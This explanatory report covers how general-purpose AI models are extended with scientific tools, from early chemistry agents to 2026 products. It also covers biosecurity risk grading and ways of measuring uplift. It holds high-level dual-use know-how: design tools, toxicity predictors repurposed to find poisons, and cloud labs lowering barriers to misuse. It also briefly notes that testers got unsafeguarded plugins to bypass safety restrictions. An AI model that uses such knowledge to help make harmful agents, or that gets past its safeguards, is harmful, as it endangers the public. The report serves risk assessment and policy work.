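# Dual-use risks of scientific tool extensions for general-purpose AI models

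## How general-purpose AI models are extended with scientific tools

Tool extensions let a general-purpose AI model use specialist software, data or procedures. Developers train general-purpose models, such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini, for many kinds of task rather than for one scientific field. On its own, such a model answers written requests with written replies, but the right extension lets it search a protein database, run a gene-sequencing analysis or send instructions to a laboratory robot. Research groups published the first well-known chemistry systems of this kind in 2023, and the AI companies now offer similar products for biology and medicine.

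Much of the software that general-purpose AI models use as scientific tools is older than the models themselves. Chemists have long had programs that predict the product of a reaction. Biologists have biological tools, which are specialist programs that predict or design things such as proteins. Many of these are AI models trained on biological data. The best known is AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence. *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools* (Bran, Cox and colleagues, 2024) argued that good chemistry software was underused because it was hard to learn and many experimental chemists lacked the computing skills. Its solution was to have a language model operate the software, so that chemists could make requests in plain English.

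These extensions can help anyone who uses them, including people who intend harm. Knowledge or technology is dual use when it can serve both beneficial and seriously harmful ends, as much of biology and chemistry can. How much an extension adds to the danger depends on its uplift, the increase in a person's chance of completing a task compared with the best means they would otherwise have. A link to a public database gives almost no uplift to an experienced bioinformatician, who already uses the database, but it might help a novice somewhat more.

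Developers assessing misuse start from a threat model, a description of who might cause harm, with what resources and by what broad steps. They may also set a capability threshold, a level of ability at which they commit in advance to stronger safeguards. To find out whether a model has reached it, testers try to bring out the model's best performance, a process called elicitation. They may use a helpful-only model, a test version without the trained refusals. Safeguards include safety classifiers, which are separate automated systems that flag or block requests or outputs in a restricted area. Under trusted access, vetted organisations or people may use capabilities that the developer withholds from the public.

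### One tool call, step by step

Suppose a student wants to see the structure of the alpha chain of human haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. Before the student types anything, the program that runs the model puts a list of available tools into the model's input. OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) explains that each of the first ChatGPT plugins came with a manifest, a short file that described what the plugin could do and how to call it. The model can use a new tool from a description like this, without being retrained.

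1. **The request.** The student asks for the structure and for some idea of how far to trust it. The program passes the question to the model together with the tool list.
2. **The choice of tool.** The model compares the question with the descriptions. A literature search would bring back papers about haemoglobin; a structure lookup fits better.
3. **The structured query.** The model writes a short machine-readable record containing the tool's name and a value for each field the tool expects. Here the field is the protein's accession number, P69905, under which the UniProt database files it. The model then stops generating text.
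4. **The result.** The surrounding program sends the query to the AlphaFold database. Back comes a file of atomic coordinates, with a confidence score for each position in the chain, and the program adds this to the conversation.
5. **The answer.** The model describes the structure in words and points out any stretch where the prediction is weak. If the database returned an error, the model can correct the query and send it again.

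The model itself has produced only text. The program and the tool carried out every action outside the conversation, and their developers can restrict what these components do. For example, OpenAI's browsing plugin could fetch web pages but could not submit forms. The company said this restriction reduced some safety risks but did not remove them.

A model that repeats the five steps in a loop is an agent. It plans, calls tools, reads the results and continues with little human input. *As OpenAI releases GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* (Buntz, 2026) describes an everyday example. Buntz, a journalist at the trade magazine *R&D World*, asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, for a web page that would take any UniProt number and display the matching AlphaFold structure. Codex first queried AlphaFold for three test proteins, including haemoglobin, to determine the format of the replies.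 It then wrote the page, took screenshots at desktop and mobile sizes, and checked that the viewer was displaying a molecule rather than an empty box. The job took about 11 minutes. Buntz estimated that this page and a second one, a map of published papers, would have taken a person hours.

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), a review of the field, identifies this kind of integration, rather than language generation alone, as the important change. It also cautions that completing a research workflow on a computer does not automate empirical science, because someone still has to do the experiment.

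### Connectors, skills, plugins, workbenches and retrained models

Companies sell several different things under overlapping names.

| Addition | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Connector | A link through which a model can query or operate an outside database, program or instrument | A link to PubMed, the index of biomedical papers |
| Skill | A package of written instructions and scripts that a model loads to carry out a particular kind of task | Quality control of single-cell RNA data |
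| Plugin | A bundle of skills, connectors or both that a user installs together | OpenAI's Life Sciences Research plugin |
| Workbench application | A program built around a model, with extensions, viewers and computing already set up | Claude Science |
| Model retrained for one field | A different model, and so not a tool extension at all | GPT-Rosalind |

A connector gives a model access to an outside service, such as Benchling, which stores laboratory records. According to Anthropic, Claude can use the Benchling connector to answer a question about last year's experiments and link to the original notebook entry. A skill is a folder of files that gives the model a method for a task, and it may need no outside connection. Anyone can write and share one. According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, the company made its skill format an open standard in December 2025, so that skills written for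 Claude also work on other companies' platforms. According to a headline in *R&D World*, the US Department of Energy has packaged the know-how of its national laboratories into 35 skills for use with coding agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

In 2023, "plugin" meant an interface to a single service, closer to what companies now call a connector, but by 2026 it usually meant the bundle.

Distinguishing an extension from a retrained model matters most for judging risk, because companies launch the two side by side. In April 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind, a model built for the life sciences, alongside a free plugin. The plugin also works with OpenAI's ordinary models, and GPT-Rosalind keeps its extra knowledge without the plugin. That knowledge gave it a fairly modest advantage on the company's own tests. *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind*, a later OpenAI announcement,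 reports that the updated model scored 27.5% on medicinal chemistry against 25.1% for the general-purpose GPT-5.5, and 21.6% against 20.4% on long genomics analyses. The gap was wider on questions about real laboratory procedures, at 63.2% against 55.8%. These tests measure useful research rather than misuse, but they suggest that a general-purpose model with a good plugin is not far behind the specialist.

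According to Anthropic's product page, *Claude Science*, the Claude Science workbench is an application that runs on the same Claude models as the user's subscription, with the same safeguards. It adds tools, database links and access to computing power. People are likely to mistake it for a new model because its name sounds like one.

### The first plugins and chemistry agents

OpenAI launched ChatGPT plugins on 23 March 2023. Most of the first dozen outside partners, such as Expedia, Instacart and Slack, offered services for travel, shopping or office work. The closest to science was Wolfram, the computation company. OpenAI also hosted two plugins itself, a web browser and an interpreter that ran Python code. It warned at the time that plugins might increase what bad actors could do, giving fraud and abuse as examples, but did not mention biology or chemistry. Its testers had found ways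 for plugins without safeguards to send fraudulent emails or bypass safety restrictions.

A chemistry agent followed within weeks. In April 2023, Bran, Cox and colleagues (2023) posted the first version of their paper on ChemCrow, which connected GPT-4 to 18 tools. General tools let it search the web and the scientific literature, run Python code and ask the user questions. Molecule tools could convert a chemical name into machine-readable notation, look up a price, check for patents or measure the similarity of two structures. Reaction tools could classify reactions, predict their products and plan syntheses, and one could send a finished plan to RoboRXN, IBM's robotic chemistry laboratory.

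ChemCrow used the robot to make an insect repellent and three known catalysts, and all four syntheses gave the expected compound. Plans generated by software often fail the robot's own checks, for instance because they specify too little solvent. A person normally has to fix them, but ChemCrow read the error messages, amended the plan until it passed, and then asked the user for permission to start. Bran and colleagues wrote that somebody with access to the same tools could use them one at a time and would probably get the same result. On that account, the agent contributed the labour and know-how of joining the tools together.

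The evaluation used 14 tasks, written with the help of expert chemists, and gave each to ChemCrow and to GPT-4 without tools. Four experts graded both sets of answers on correctness of the chemistry, quality of reasoning and completeness. They preferred ChemCrow, most clearly on the harder tasks, and *A review of large language models and autonomous agents in chemistry* reports scores of 9.24 out of 10 for ChemCrow and 4.79 for GPT-4 alone. The two scored about the same on quality of reasoning, as expected when the same model does the reasoning in both, so the gain came from the facts the tools supplied. GPT-4 alone did better on easy tasks with well-known molecules, such as paracetamol, where it could answer from memory.

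The study was small, with four markers and 14 tasks, and the developers acknowledge that helping to choose the tasks could have biased the results. The scores have held up less well than a side result about automated marking. When Bran and colleagues had GPT-4 mark the answers in place of the chemists, it gave higher marks to those written without tools, because they were fluent and looked complete, even where the chemistry was wrong.

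ChemCrow also had a built-in safety check. When a user asked how to make a molecule, the software compared it with international lists of chemical weapons and their precursors, and stopped if it found a match. The version published in 2024 added a warning for molecules that closely resemble a listed one. Other tools checked for explosives and summarised handling hazards. Bran and colleagues thought the system needed little more than this, because its risks resembled those of the separate tools, most of which were already public. They added that this could change if someone connected a tool with notable new risks. Their public version of ChemCrow has 12 of the tools.

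The second early system, Coscientist, came from Carnegie Mellon University and Emerald Cloud Lab, a company that lets customers operate its laboratory remotely. Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues (2023) described it in *Autonomous chemical research with large language models*. GPT-4 acted as the planner and could use four commands: search the web, run Python code, search technical documentation, and carry out an experiment. The researchers demonstrated the system on six kinds of task, from planning the synthesis of common compounds to controlling a robot that measures out liquids.

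Coscientist's most demanding test was to design and run two standard reactions with the chemicals on hand. It looked up the reactions, worked out the volumes and wrote a program for the robot. The program failed at first because it contained a wrong command for the heating module, which was released after GPT-4's training data ended. Coscientist searched the manual, corrected the program and ran it, and chemical analysis found the intended product of both reactions. People made none of the decisions, but they carried the sample plates between machines. In another task, finding three coloured liquids on a plate, the system needed a hint about how colours absorb light.

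Boiko and colleagues were more cautious about release than the ChemCrow group. Citing safety, they chose to withhold the full code, data and prompts until the United States had regulations for AI in science, and published a simpler version in the meantime. They also noted that others could reproduce the work with agent software already freely available, so withholding these materials may have provided little protection.

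### From research prototypes to products

Agents of this kind soon used more than 18 tools. *A Survey of Scientific Large Language Models* (2025) describes SciToolAgent, which organizes hundreds of tools in a graph that records each tool's function, prerequisites, inputs, and outputs. The agent uses the graph to choose a tool, chain several together, and switch to another when one fails.

The companies then began to package scientific tools for ordinary subscribers. Anthropic's Claude for Life Sciences, launched in October 2025, added connectors to Benchling, PubMed, BioRender (a library of scientific illustrations), Scholar Gateway (peer-reviewed papers provided by the publisher Wiley), Synapse.org (a platform where researchers share and analyse data) and 10x Genomics (tools for analysing the activity of genes in single cells). It initially included one scientific skill, for checking and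 filtering single-cell data. Anthropic announced the package alongside a benchmark result for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 0.83 on questions about laboratory protocols, against a human baseline of 0.79. That score is for the model, and the announcement included no measurement of what the connectors or the skill added to it. In January 2026 Anthropic added tools for clinical trials and regulatory work, including a connector to the trial-software company Medidata.

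OpenAI released its free plugin on 16 April 2026. *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the plugin as a set of skills that gives Codex access to more than 50 public databases, literature sources and biology tools. The skills cover human genetics, gene function, protein structure, biochemistry, clinical evidence and searches for public studies, and their routine uses include structure lookups like the one above. Anyone who uses Codex can install the plugin, whereas GPT-Rosalind is open only to organisations that OpenAI has vetted. The announcement describes safeguards for the model but mentions no separate misuse assessment of the plugin. OpenAI later released a second free plugin, which analyses the output of DNA and RNA sequencing machines. It presents the two as complementary because the first finds outside evidence and the second processes a laboratory's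 own data. OpenAI has also added viewers to Codex so that scientists can inspect sequences and structures.

Claude Science, which Anthropic released in a test version on 30 June 2026, sets up more for the user than either company's earlier packages. A coordinating agent can use more than 60 skills and connectors and can start other agents for parts of a job. A reviewer agent checks citations and calculations. The application also runs large computations on a laptop or a laboratory's own cluster. It can scale an analysis from one graphics processor to hundreds, and it asks before using new resources. According to Anthropic's *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available* (2026), a set of skills from the chip company NVIDIA connects it to biological AI models. These include Evo 2, which was trained on DNA sequences, and the structure predictors Boltz-2 and OpenFold3. None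 of the six connectors from October 2025 linked to a model of this kind.

Users can also add to the list by saving any procedure as a new skill or connecting their own tools, and every later session will have these additions. The capabilities of a given copy of Claude Science therefore depend partly on its owner. According to Anthropic's *The Claude Science product guide* (2026), the program runs on the owner's machines and keeps data, computing and agents there, but the content of prompts and replies still goes to Anthropic.

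Anthropic and OpenAI have both widened access since the summer. Claude Science now runs on Windows as well as macOS and Linux, and in August Anthropic promised scientists 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions (*Expanding our support for scientists*, 2026). The same month, it gave business customers an automatic scan for malicious content in other people's skills and plugins, and in September it opened a portal for outside developers to submit plugins for review. The scan protects users from malicious extensions but does not address the misuse of sound extensions by malicious users. On 15 October, OpenAI offered eligible university laboratories sponsored access to GPT-Rosalind, which it pairs with its own workbench (*Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs*).

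Models are also being connected more closely to physical laboratories. In February 2026 OpenAI reported connecting GPT-5 to the automated laboratory of the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, where the model proposed experiments, received the results and proposed more. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), this setup cut the cost of producing a protein by 40%.

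Scientists normally use biological tools to design proteins. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published on 24 November 2026, reports that the company's general-purpose models can design protein structures and sequences by reasoning and writing code. Laboratory tests found evidence that the designs bound to their targets in five cases. If a general-purpose model can do part of this work without a biological tool, removing the tool no longer removes all of the ability it provided.

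## Which scientific tools carry misuse risk

Packages such as Claude Science and OpenAI's plugin combine tools whose misuse risk varies widely. Some look up papers, some help design proteins, and a few can pass work to a laboratory. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, published the brief *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* in 2026. It concentrates on tools that contribute to biological design, engineering, optimisation or experiment planning, and largely sets aside those for classification, interpretation and quality control.

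The simplest way to sort scientific tools is by whether they retrieve published information, analyse data, predict properties, generate new designs, or act in the physical world. Concern about misuse tends to rise in that order, though a tool that predicts a dangerous property can be more concerning than one that designs something harmless.

### Retrieving and analysing

A retrieval tool searches a database or paper archive and returns published material. It gives the model exact, recent records that the model would otherwise have to recall from training, sometimes wrongly. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a report by a US expert committee, describes a growing group of language-model platforms that help students and researchers absorb a field's literature and interpret complex data.

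Someone with bad intentions could use an ordinary search engine to find the same papers a model would. But the model can also select, read and explain them, which could matter a good deal to a novice. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, distinguishes this danger from the one posed by design tools: language models could lower the informational barriers to an attack, while design tools could make the biological agent more harmful. In *General purpose models for the chemical sciences*, Alampara, Aneesh and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model gives a malicious novice anything beyond what the internet already offers. They thought such models may not create new risks on their own but can amplify existing ones.

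Analysis tools work on data the user already has, such as the output of a sequencing machine. They save experts time and let non-experts do work that once required a programmer. To misuse one, a person needs data worth analysing, which usually means running an experiment first.

The exception is an interpreter that runs whatever code the model writes. An agent can use it to install a design tool from public code or build a new one, so a general analysis tool can give access to the more sensitive classes. *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (Teran, 2026), a review for the Nuclear Threat Initiative that draws on expert interviews, found that coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex had made the code of biological tools more accessible than the dedicated scientific agents of mid-2025 had.

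### Predicting properties and generating designs

A predictor estimates properties of a molecule, protein or genetic sequence. AlphaFold estimates a protein's shape, and other programs estimate how a chemical will behave, whether it will be toxic, or what its spectrum will look like. A model with such a tool can estimate in seconds what would otherwise take an experiment to measure, so its user can discard most candidates before buying anything.

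A prediction tool's potential for misuse depends on the property it predicts. A program that predicts spectra mainly helps people identify samples, and its users could include weapons inspectors. A program that predicts how transmissible or drug-resistant a virus would be from its sequence is much more sensitive. *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, describes these more sensitive tools as a fairly small part of the group's database but particularly relevant to biosecurity.

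Design tools propose things that may never have existed. According to Epoch AI, protein engineering and small-molecule design account for around half of its database, and genetic modification for another 13%. Because these tools can take a model beyond anything people have published, they are valuable in medicine but also worry biosecurity specialists. Governments can list known agents and control the materials for making them, but a new design may match nothing on the list, which is also a problem for companies that screen DNA orders.

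In chemistry, this class includes retrosynthesis software, which works backwards from a target molecule to simpler starting materials. In March 2026, an AI working group set up by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning such weapons, reported in *Artificial Intelligence* that making highly toxic chemicals has historically required controlled materials, specialised equipment and extensive tacit knowledge, the practical skill that chemists acquire by troubleshooting and scaling up reactions. Planning software can now help with some of this skilled work and shorten the search for a workable route. Some vendors offer it with little or no check on users' identities. The group recommended that the OPCW keep an up-to-date list of vendors, paying special attention to platforms that anyone can use without verification.

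A dangerous design causes harm only if someone makes it and it works. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* notes that scientists would have to synthesise and test an AI-generated biological design to learn whether it has any value beyond the model's prediction. Alampara and colleagues likewise think the risks in chemistry, though serious, might remain manageable because making a substance takes equipment, scarce or regulated reagents and, above all, tacit knowledge.

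### Automated and cloud laboratories

Tools that act in the physical world are directly relevant to those practical barriers. The OPCW working group distinguishes two kinds of automated laboratory. A cloud laboratory accepts instructions over the web, and the provider's robots carry them out at its site. Customers pay by subscription, by institutional agreement or per use. The group cites a 2025 RAND study that identified 15 organisations offering such services. In a self-driving laboratory, software also uses the result of one experiment to choose the conditions for the next. Researchers use these systems in chemistry and materials science, still mostly in advanced research settings, but the equipment is becoming more modular and easier to buy.

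Connecting a model to either kind lets it test its predictions and replaces some of the practical skill a user would otherwise need. It also makes it less effective to watch for suspicious purchases of chemicals and equipment, as authorities have long done, because the customer of a cloud laboratory may never handle them. The OPCW group therefore expects more of the warning signs, such as unusual patterns of requests, to appear in digital records.

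A cloud laboratory has an operator who can check customers' identities, inspect each job and keep a log. No one can do this when a user runs an open-source design program on a private computer. Physical execution may have the most serious consequences, but it may also be easier to police than design if operators carry out these checks.

As of April 2026, cloud laboratories were still limited. Teran reports that GPT-5, working with Ginkgo Bioworks, designed and ran 36,000 experiments. But experts interviewed for the same review described cloud laboratories as largely "monomodular", meaning that each could automate particular workflows but could not switch among the varied tasks of a human researcher.

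### The Global Risk Index

A tool's class is only a rough guide to its risk, since two protein-design programs can differ greatly in how powerful they are and who can obtain them. The Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools grades tools individually. RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published it in September 2025.

Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, a presentation by a RAND Europe researcher, sets out the method. The team first defined eight categories:

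- viral vector design
- protein engineering
- small biomolecule design
- genetic modification and genome design
- pathogen property prediction
- host–pathogen interaction prediction
- immune system modelling and vaccine design
- experimental design, simulation and automation

Most of these are kinds of prediction or design, and none covers literature search. The team then collected 1,131 tools: 890 from a search of the literature, 196 from experts and 45 from a targeted search. It judged that 367 might have frontier capabilities, meaning they were among the most advanced of their kind. It chose 57 finalists from these, aiming for a range of tasks, software designs and misuse-relevant capabilities.

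Each finalist received a composite score that combined its misuse-relevant capability (how far its functions could contribute to harm) with its maturity and availability (how developed it was and how easily people could get it). RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* gives the number of tools in the top two grades, Red and Amber.

| Grade | Tools | Share of the 57 |
|---|---|---|
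| Action recommended (Red) | 13 | 23% |
| Consider action, case by case (Amber) | 15 | 26% |
| No immediate action required | 29 | 51% |

The 23% applies only to the 57 finalists, which were advanced tools selected partly for the capabilities that cause concern, and not to biological software in general. The 13 Red tools are little more than 1% of everything the team collected, but the team never graded most of the others, so they can't be assumed safe. The index does not identify the tools it assessed. Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues (2026), in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, interpreted this as a deliberate precaution and took the same precaution in their own work. They note that protein engineering has the most tools in need of immediate action of any category.

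The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that eight of the 13 Red tools (61.5%) are fully open source. It also cites a separate survey of 375 biological AI tools, only 3% of which had any safeguards. Zakaria points out that nobody can recall an open-source tool after its release. Because availability counts towards the score, a developer could raise a tool's grade just by publishing it.

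The index relies on published information about the tools rather than on attempts to misuse them. *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, gives a reason for this approach. Chatbots are usually tested by red-teaming, in which testers try to get harmful help from the model. Testing a design tool this way might require creating a new virus and measuring its virulence, which would probably be too dangerous and too expensive. GovAI suggests that governments instead regularly survey the literature for evidence of dangerous capabilities. The weakness of this method is that the grades depend on the quality of the papers, and a developer may exaggerate a tool's accuracy or never examine the function that matters most for misuse. Zakaria therefore treats the index as a way to decide which tools need deeper testing first.

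It will also go out of date quickly, because most of the finalists had appeared within 18 months of the research. RAND describes existing assessments as mostly static. The planned successor is an observatory that will search for new tools automatically and send the most likely concerns to experts for review. Developers will be able to enter a tool's characteristics and their release plans into a calculator that estimates its risk. Summaries will be public, but only trusted government users will see the details.

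No such grading covers the other sciences as thoroughly. The index covers only biology, and the OPCW's mandate is chemical weapons, so neither grades tools for nuclear or radiological work. The OPCW group discusses materials science mainly in connection with self-driving laboratories, where the concern is what similar equipment could do with toxic chemicals.

### Three hard cases

A link to a literature database belongs in the lowest risk class, and almost nothing about the software could move it higher, because the risk comes from what the papers contain. If a journal prints a dangerous result in full, every search tool can return it, so restricting the link would achieve little while the papers stayed online. Publishers have most of the control, since search tools can't return details that editors leave out. The OPCW group records that in 2025 the National Academies held a workshop where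 journal editors and scientific societies discussed policies for publishing computer modelling of biological agents.

Toxicity predictors are hard to classify by misuse risk because the predictions drug companies use to drop harmful compounds early could also help someone looking for a poison. The best-known demonstration is *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), by Urbina and colleagues. To find out how easily a commercial system for proposing new drug molecules could be misused, they had it look for toxic ones. According to the OPCW group, it generated tens of thousands of molecules with very high predicted toxicity, including structures related to known chemical weapons.

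These were computer predictions, and Alampara and colleagues stress that making such compounds is far beyond most non-state groups. But the study showed that someone could use a product built for medicine to search for harmful molecules, without building a weapons tool from scratch. It also suggested that assessing a predictor alone may understate its risk, because much depends on whether the user also has a generator. The OPCW group saw a defensive use for the same ability, since inspectors could use AI models to identify chemicals of concern that are not yet on the treaty's lists.

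The third case is a protein-design model built for medicines. It is meant to design proteins that bind tightly to a chosen target in the human body, but it has no way to check why a user chose that target. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that sorts biological AI into risk tiers, rates protein design as moderate risk but adds that the tier depends on context. Such a tool becomes a leading concern when its user also has access to synthesis. The tiers take account of capability, accessibility and the possible consequences of the affected biological function, and the review presents them as a rough guide for governance rather than a validated scoring system.

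The review's moderate rating for protein design covers the whole class of tools, whereas the Global Risk Index picked out some of the most advanced ones and gave weight to how easily people can obtain them. The rating is therefore compatible with the index's finding that protein engineering has the most tools needing action. A medicines model could fall almost anywhere between these two assessments, depending on how its developer releases it. Google DeepMind, for example, limits its protein-design system AlphaProteo to selected researchers, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Other companies sell design as an online service, which Teran describes as giving customers fairly open access to the capability while the model stays private.

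### What biological design tools can and cannot do

How much concern design tools warrant depends on how complex a design they can produce. The National Academies committee found in 2025 that they could design single biomolecules, such as proteins, but not a new virus from scratch. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* also reported that biological models had limited ability to predict pathogenesis, the process by which an infection causes disease. The committee noted a "distinct lack of empirical data" on the biosecurity risks of these tools, so it based its conclusions more on the software's general capabilities than on tests of misuse. CSIS similarly judged the design of dangerous new organisms to be considerably beyond the most advanced systems, but warned that it might be closer than it seemed.

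One of those limits has since been overcome in a narrow case. In January 2026 Zakaria described work that used generative AI to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. The researchers then made the viruses in a laboratory, where they infected and killed *E. coli*. The biosecurity researcher Richard Moulange told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that people could now "go beyond nature in this very narrow subdomain of biology". Bacteriophages have small genomes and do not infect people, so the experiment is good evidence that AI can help design a simple working virus, but much weaker evidence about viruses that cause human disease.

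Designing single proteins, already possible in 2025, has become faster and easier. Teran describes RFdiffusion3, an open-source program released in December 2025, which combines abilities that previously required several specialised models and runs about ten times faster than its predecessor. Researchers using an RFdiffusion model also reported proteins that bound their targets about as strongly as therapeutic antibodies. The experts Teran interviewed called these advances refinements rather than a fundamental shift, but the interviews took place before OpenAI's general-purpose models designed proteins without a specialist tool.

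Prediction has improved less evenly. Teran found that biological models still performed poorly on cases unlike their training data, especially when predicting the effects of mutations in viruses. Those effects are among biosecurity specialists' main concerns, and RAND notes that several of the index's Red tools perform functions such as predicting which mutations might help a pandemic pathogen evade immunity. A tool with a high grade may therefore still be unreliable in unfamiliar cases. Specialised programs also outperform large general DNA models at some tasks, though further training might close the gap. Teran's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025-2026* (2026) listed poor data and the complexity of biology among the main constraints.

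Automated laboratories could loosen the constraint on data. The experts in Teran's spring review expect that, within two to five years, systems will design molecules, test them and retrain on the results in a continuous cycle. Such systems might also remove much of the need for laboratory expertise, which still limits who can turn a digital design into something that works.

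## How a tool and a model together can do more than either alone

A protein-design program is of little use to someone who cannot install it, prepare its input or interpret its output. A general-purpose model can often do these jobs, so it may make the program useful to such people. The two together may also let an expert attempt something they previously could not. Biosecurity researchers treat these as separate effects.

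An addition lowers the barrier to entry if it reduces what people need to do things that specialists can already do, which gives less skilled people a better chance of succeeding. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) lists these needs as expertise, time and resources. An addition raises the ceiling if it increases the most that specialists can achieve, which gives them a better chance at tasks they used to fail. One addition can do both.

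### Sandbrink's distinction

*Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) argued that language models such as GPT-4 would mainly lower barriers to misuse, because they can explain existing knowledge at the user's level and help troubleshoot experiments. Sandbrink thought they were less likely to take an expert much further. Biological design tools, a term Sandbrink introduced, would mainly raise the ceiling of capability, because they can propose new proteins and might one day design whole organisms.

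On this account, each kind of AI had a built-in limit. Language models gave many people access only to existing knowledge. Design tools offered something new, but using them for harm would still take considerable skill, time and resources, and very few people have the motive.

Sandbrink expected that combining language models with biological design tools would overcome the limits of each. A schematic in the paper shows the capabilities of people who might misuse biology. Language models raise everyone's capability but barely raise the maximum, while design tools raise the maximum. Together they raise the maximum and bring it within reach of a significant number of people. Sandbrink suggested that this could happen if models gave design tools a plain-language interface, if AI laboratory assistants helped people make what the tools had designed, or if models became better at design than the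 specialised tools. Sandbrink called these risks largely speculative. Products such as Claude Science now provide the plain-language interface, and the proteins that OpenAI's general-purpose models designed in 2026 are a step towards models doing the design themselves.

### Why agents weaken the distinction

In its July 2026 brief on agents and biological tools, the Frontier Model Forum said it expects agents that operate these tools to contribute to both effects. It no longer assigned one effect to models and the other to tools.

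Many advanced tools require knowledge of computing as well as biology. Users have to choose the right program, work from a command line, format the input, write scripts, interpret technical output and pass results from one program to the next. An agent can help with all of this or do some of it unaided. As the Forum points out, a model can lower this barrier without advancing biology, simply by reducing the expertise people need to use what already exists.

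Experts gain from the same abilities. An expert using a design program may have time to examine a few dozen candidates by hand, while an agent could work through thousands and refine the best ones. The Forum also expects agents to coordinate projects that need several tools, which could make some designs practical for the first time. The agent therefore seems to do more than lower a barrier, because the same automation that spares a novice from learning the command line lets an expert search much more widely.

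The Forum concludes that a model and a tool together may have capabilities that are "not readily apparent when either is evaluated in isolation". It based the brief on conversations with experts rather than new measurements, and it words most of its claims as possibilities. The point still deserves to be taken seriously because nobody could test every combination of tools to find the useful ones. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years. These tools can form more than 600,000 pairs, most of which would be useless.

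### Uplift and the choice of baseline

The uplift from a model and a tool together is a difference between two chances:

Uplift = P(success with model and tool) − P(success with the best alternative)

Both chances must refer to the same person, task, time limit and budget. In a harmless example, a student wants a laundry enzyme that can survive a hotter wash and has one afternoon to choose a single change that will make the protein more stable. The student succeeds if a laboratory later confirms the improvement. The values below are invented for illustration.

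| | Without the stability predictor | With the stability predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Without the model | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| With the model | 0.20 | 0.55 |

With only a textbook and a search engine, the student mostly guesses. The predictor alone helps a little, but the student struggles with the input format and misreads some of the scores. The model alone suggests sensible changes from general principles but cannot check them. When the model can run the predictor, it scores every possible change, discards those likely to stop the enzyme working, and recommends one of the best that remain.

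The uplift depends on what the student could otherwise use. It would be 0.55 − 0.05 = 0.50 if neither the model nor the predictor were available, and 0.45 if the predictor were already free to download. If the model were already on sale, adding the predictor would give an uplift of 0.35.

A company that adds a connector to an existing product will naturally use the last of these baselines. Each addition could then look small against the product before it, while the total grows large. A fixed baseline avoids this problem. For example, OpenAI's threshold for helping novices with known biological or chemical threats, quoted in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), compares the model with the tools available in 2021.

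*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines uplift as a ratio instead of a difference, dividing a person's performance with AI by the same person's performance without it. The person has conventional tools in both cases. The student's ratio would be 11 against the textbook and 2.75 against the model alone. Because a ratio has no units, researchers can compare tasks scored in different ways. If the person could not do the task without AI, the ratio is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a warning that the system has given someone a new capability.

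But ratios can mislead when the baseline is tiny. Raising a success rate from 0.001 to 0.005 is a fivefold increase but adds only four successes per thousand attempts, while raising it from 0.40 to 0.80 is only a twofold increase but adds 400. The difference is usually more useful for estimating harm, although a high ratio may be an early sign that a barrier is weakening.

Vaccaro and colleagues also distinguish uplift from synergy, which occurs only when the person and the AI together outperform the better of the two working alone. Uplift without synergy is also a misuse concern. A model that could do the whole task unaided would give a novice enormous uplift but no synergy, because the novice would only pass on its answer.

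Published uplift figures are hard to compare because organisations use "uplift" to mean different things. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), RAND has used it for any increase in human performance from access to AI, while the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) has tied it to the ways bad actors might use AI. OpenAI has used it for changes in performance from one model version to the next, which involves no human comparison.

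### Measuring the interaction

Uplift shows how much better someone does, but not whether the model and the tool reinforce each other. For that, researchers need the interaction. If V is the chance of success in each of the four conditions, then:

Interaction = V(both) − V(model) − V(tool) + V(neither)

For the student, this is 0.55 − 0.20 − 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.30. The model alone adds 0.15 to the starting chance of 0.05, and the predictor alone adds 0.05. If the two gains only added up, the student's chance with both would be 0.25. It is 0.55, and the extra 0.30 comes from using them together. Someone who tested the model and the predictor separately and added the gains would expect 30 fewer successes in a hundred attempts.

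The formula comes from ordinary statistics. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* (Walter and Belo, 2023) gives it for trials in which patients receive one treatment, the other, both or neither. Epidemiologists call it the interaction contrast, according to *Identification of an additive interaction using parameter regularization and model selection*.

Measuring the interaction requires all four conditions. *DRYLAB-Bench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models chose risk-relevant protein mutations. Their average score was 0.359 without biological tools and 0.475 with tools and further rounds of revision. The difference of 0.116 corresponds to V(both) − V(model), but the interaction can't be calculated without a score for the tools alone.

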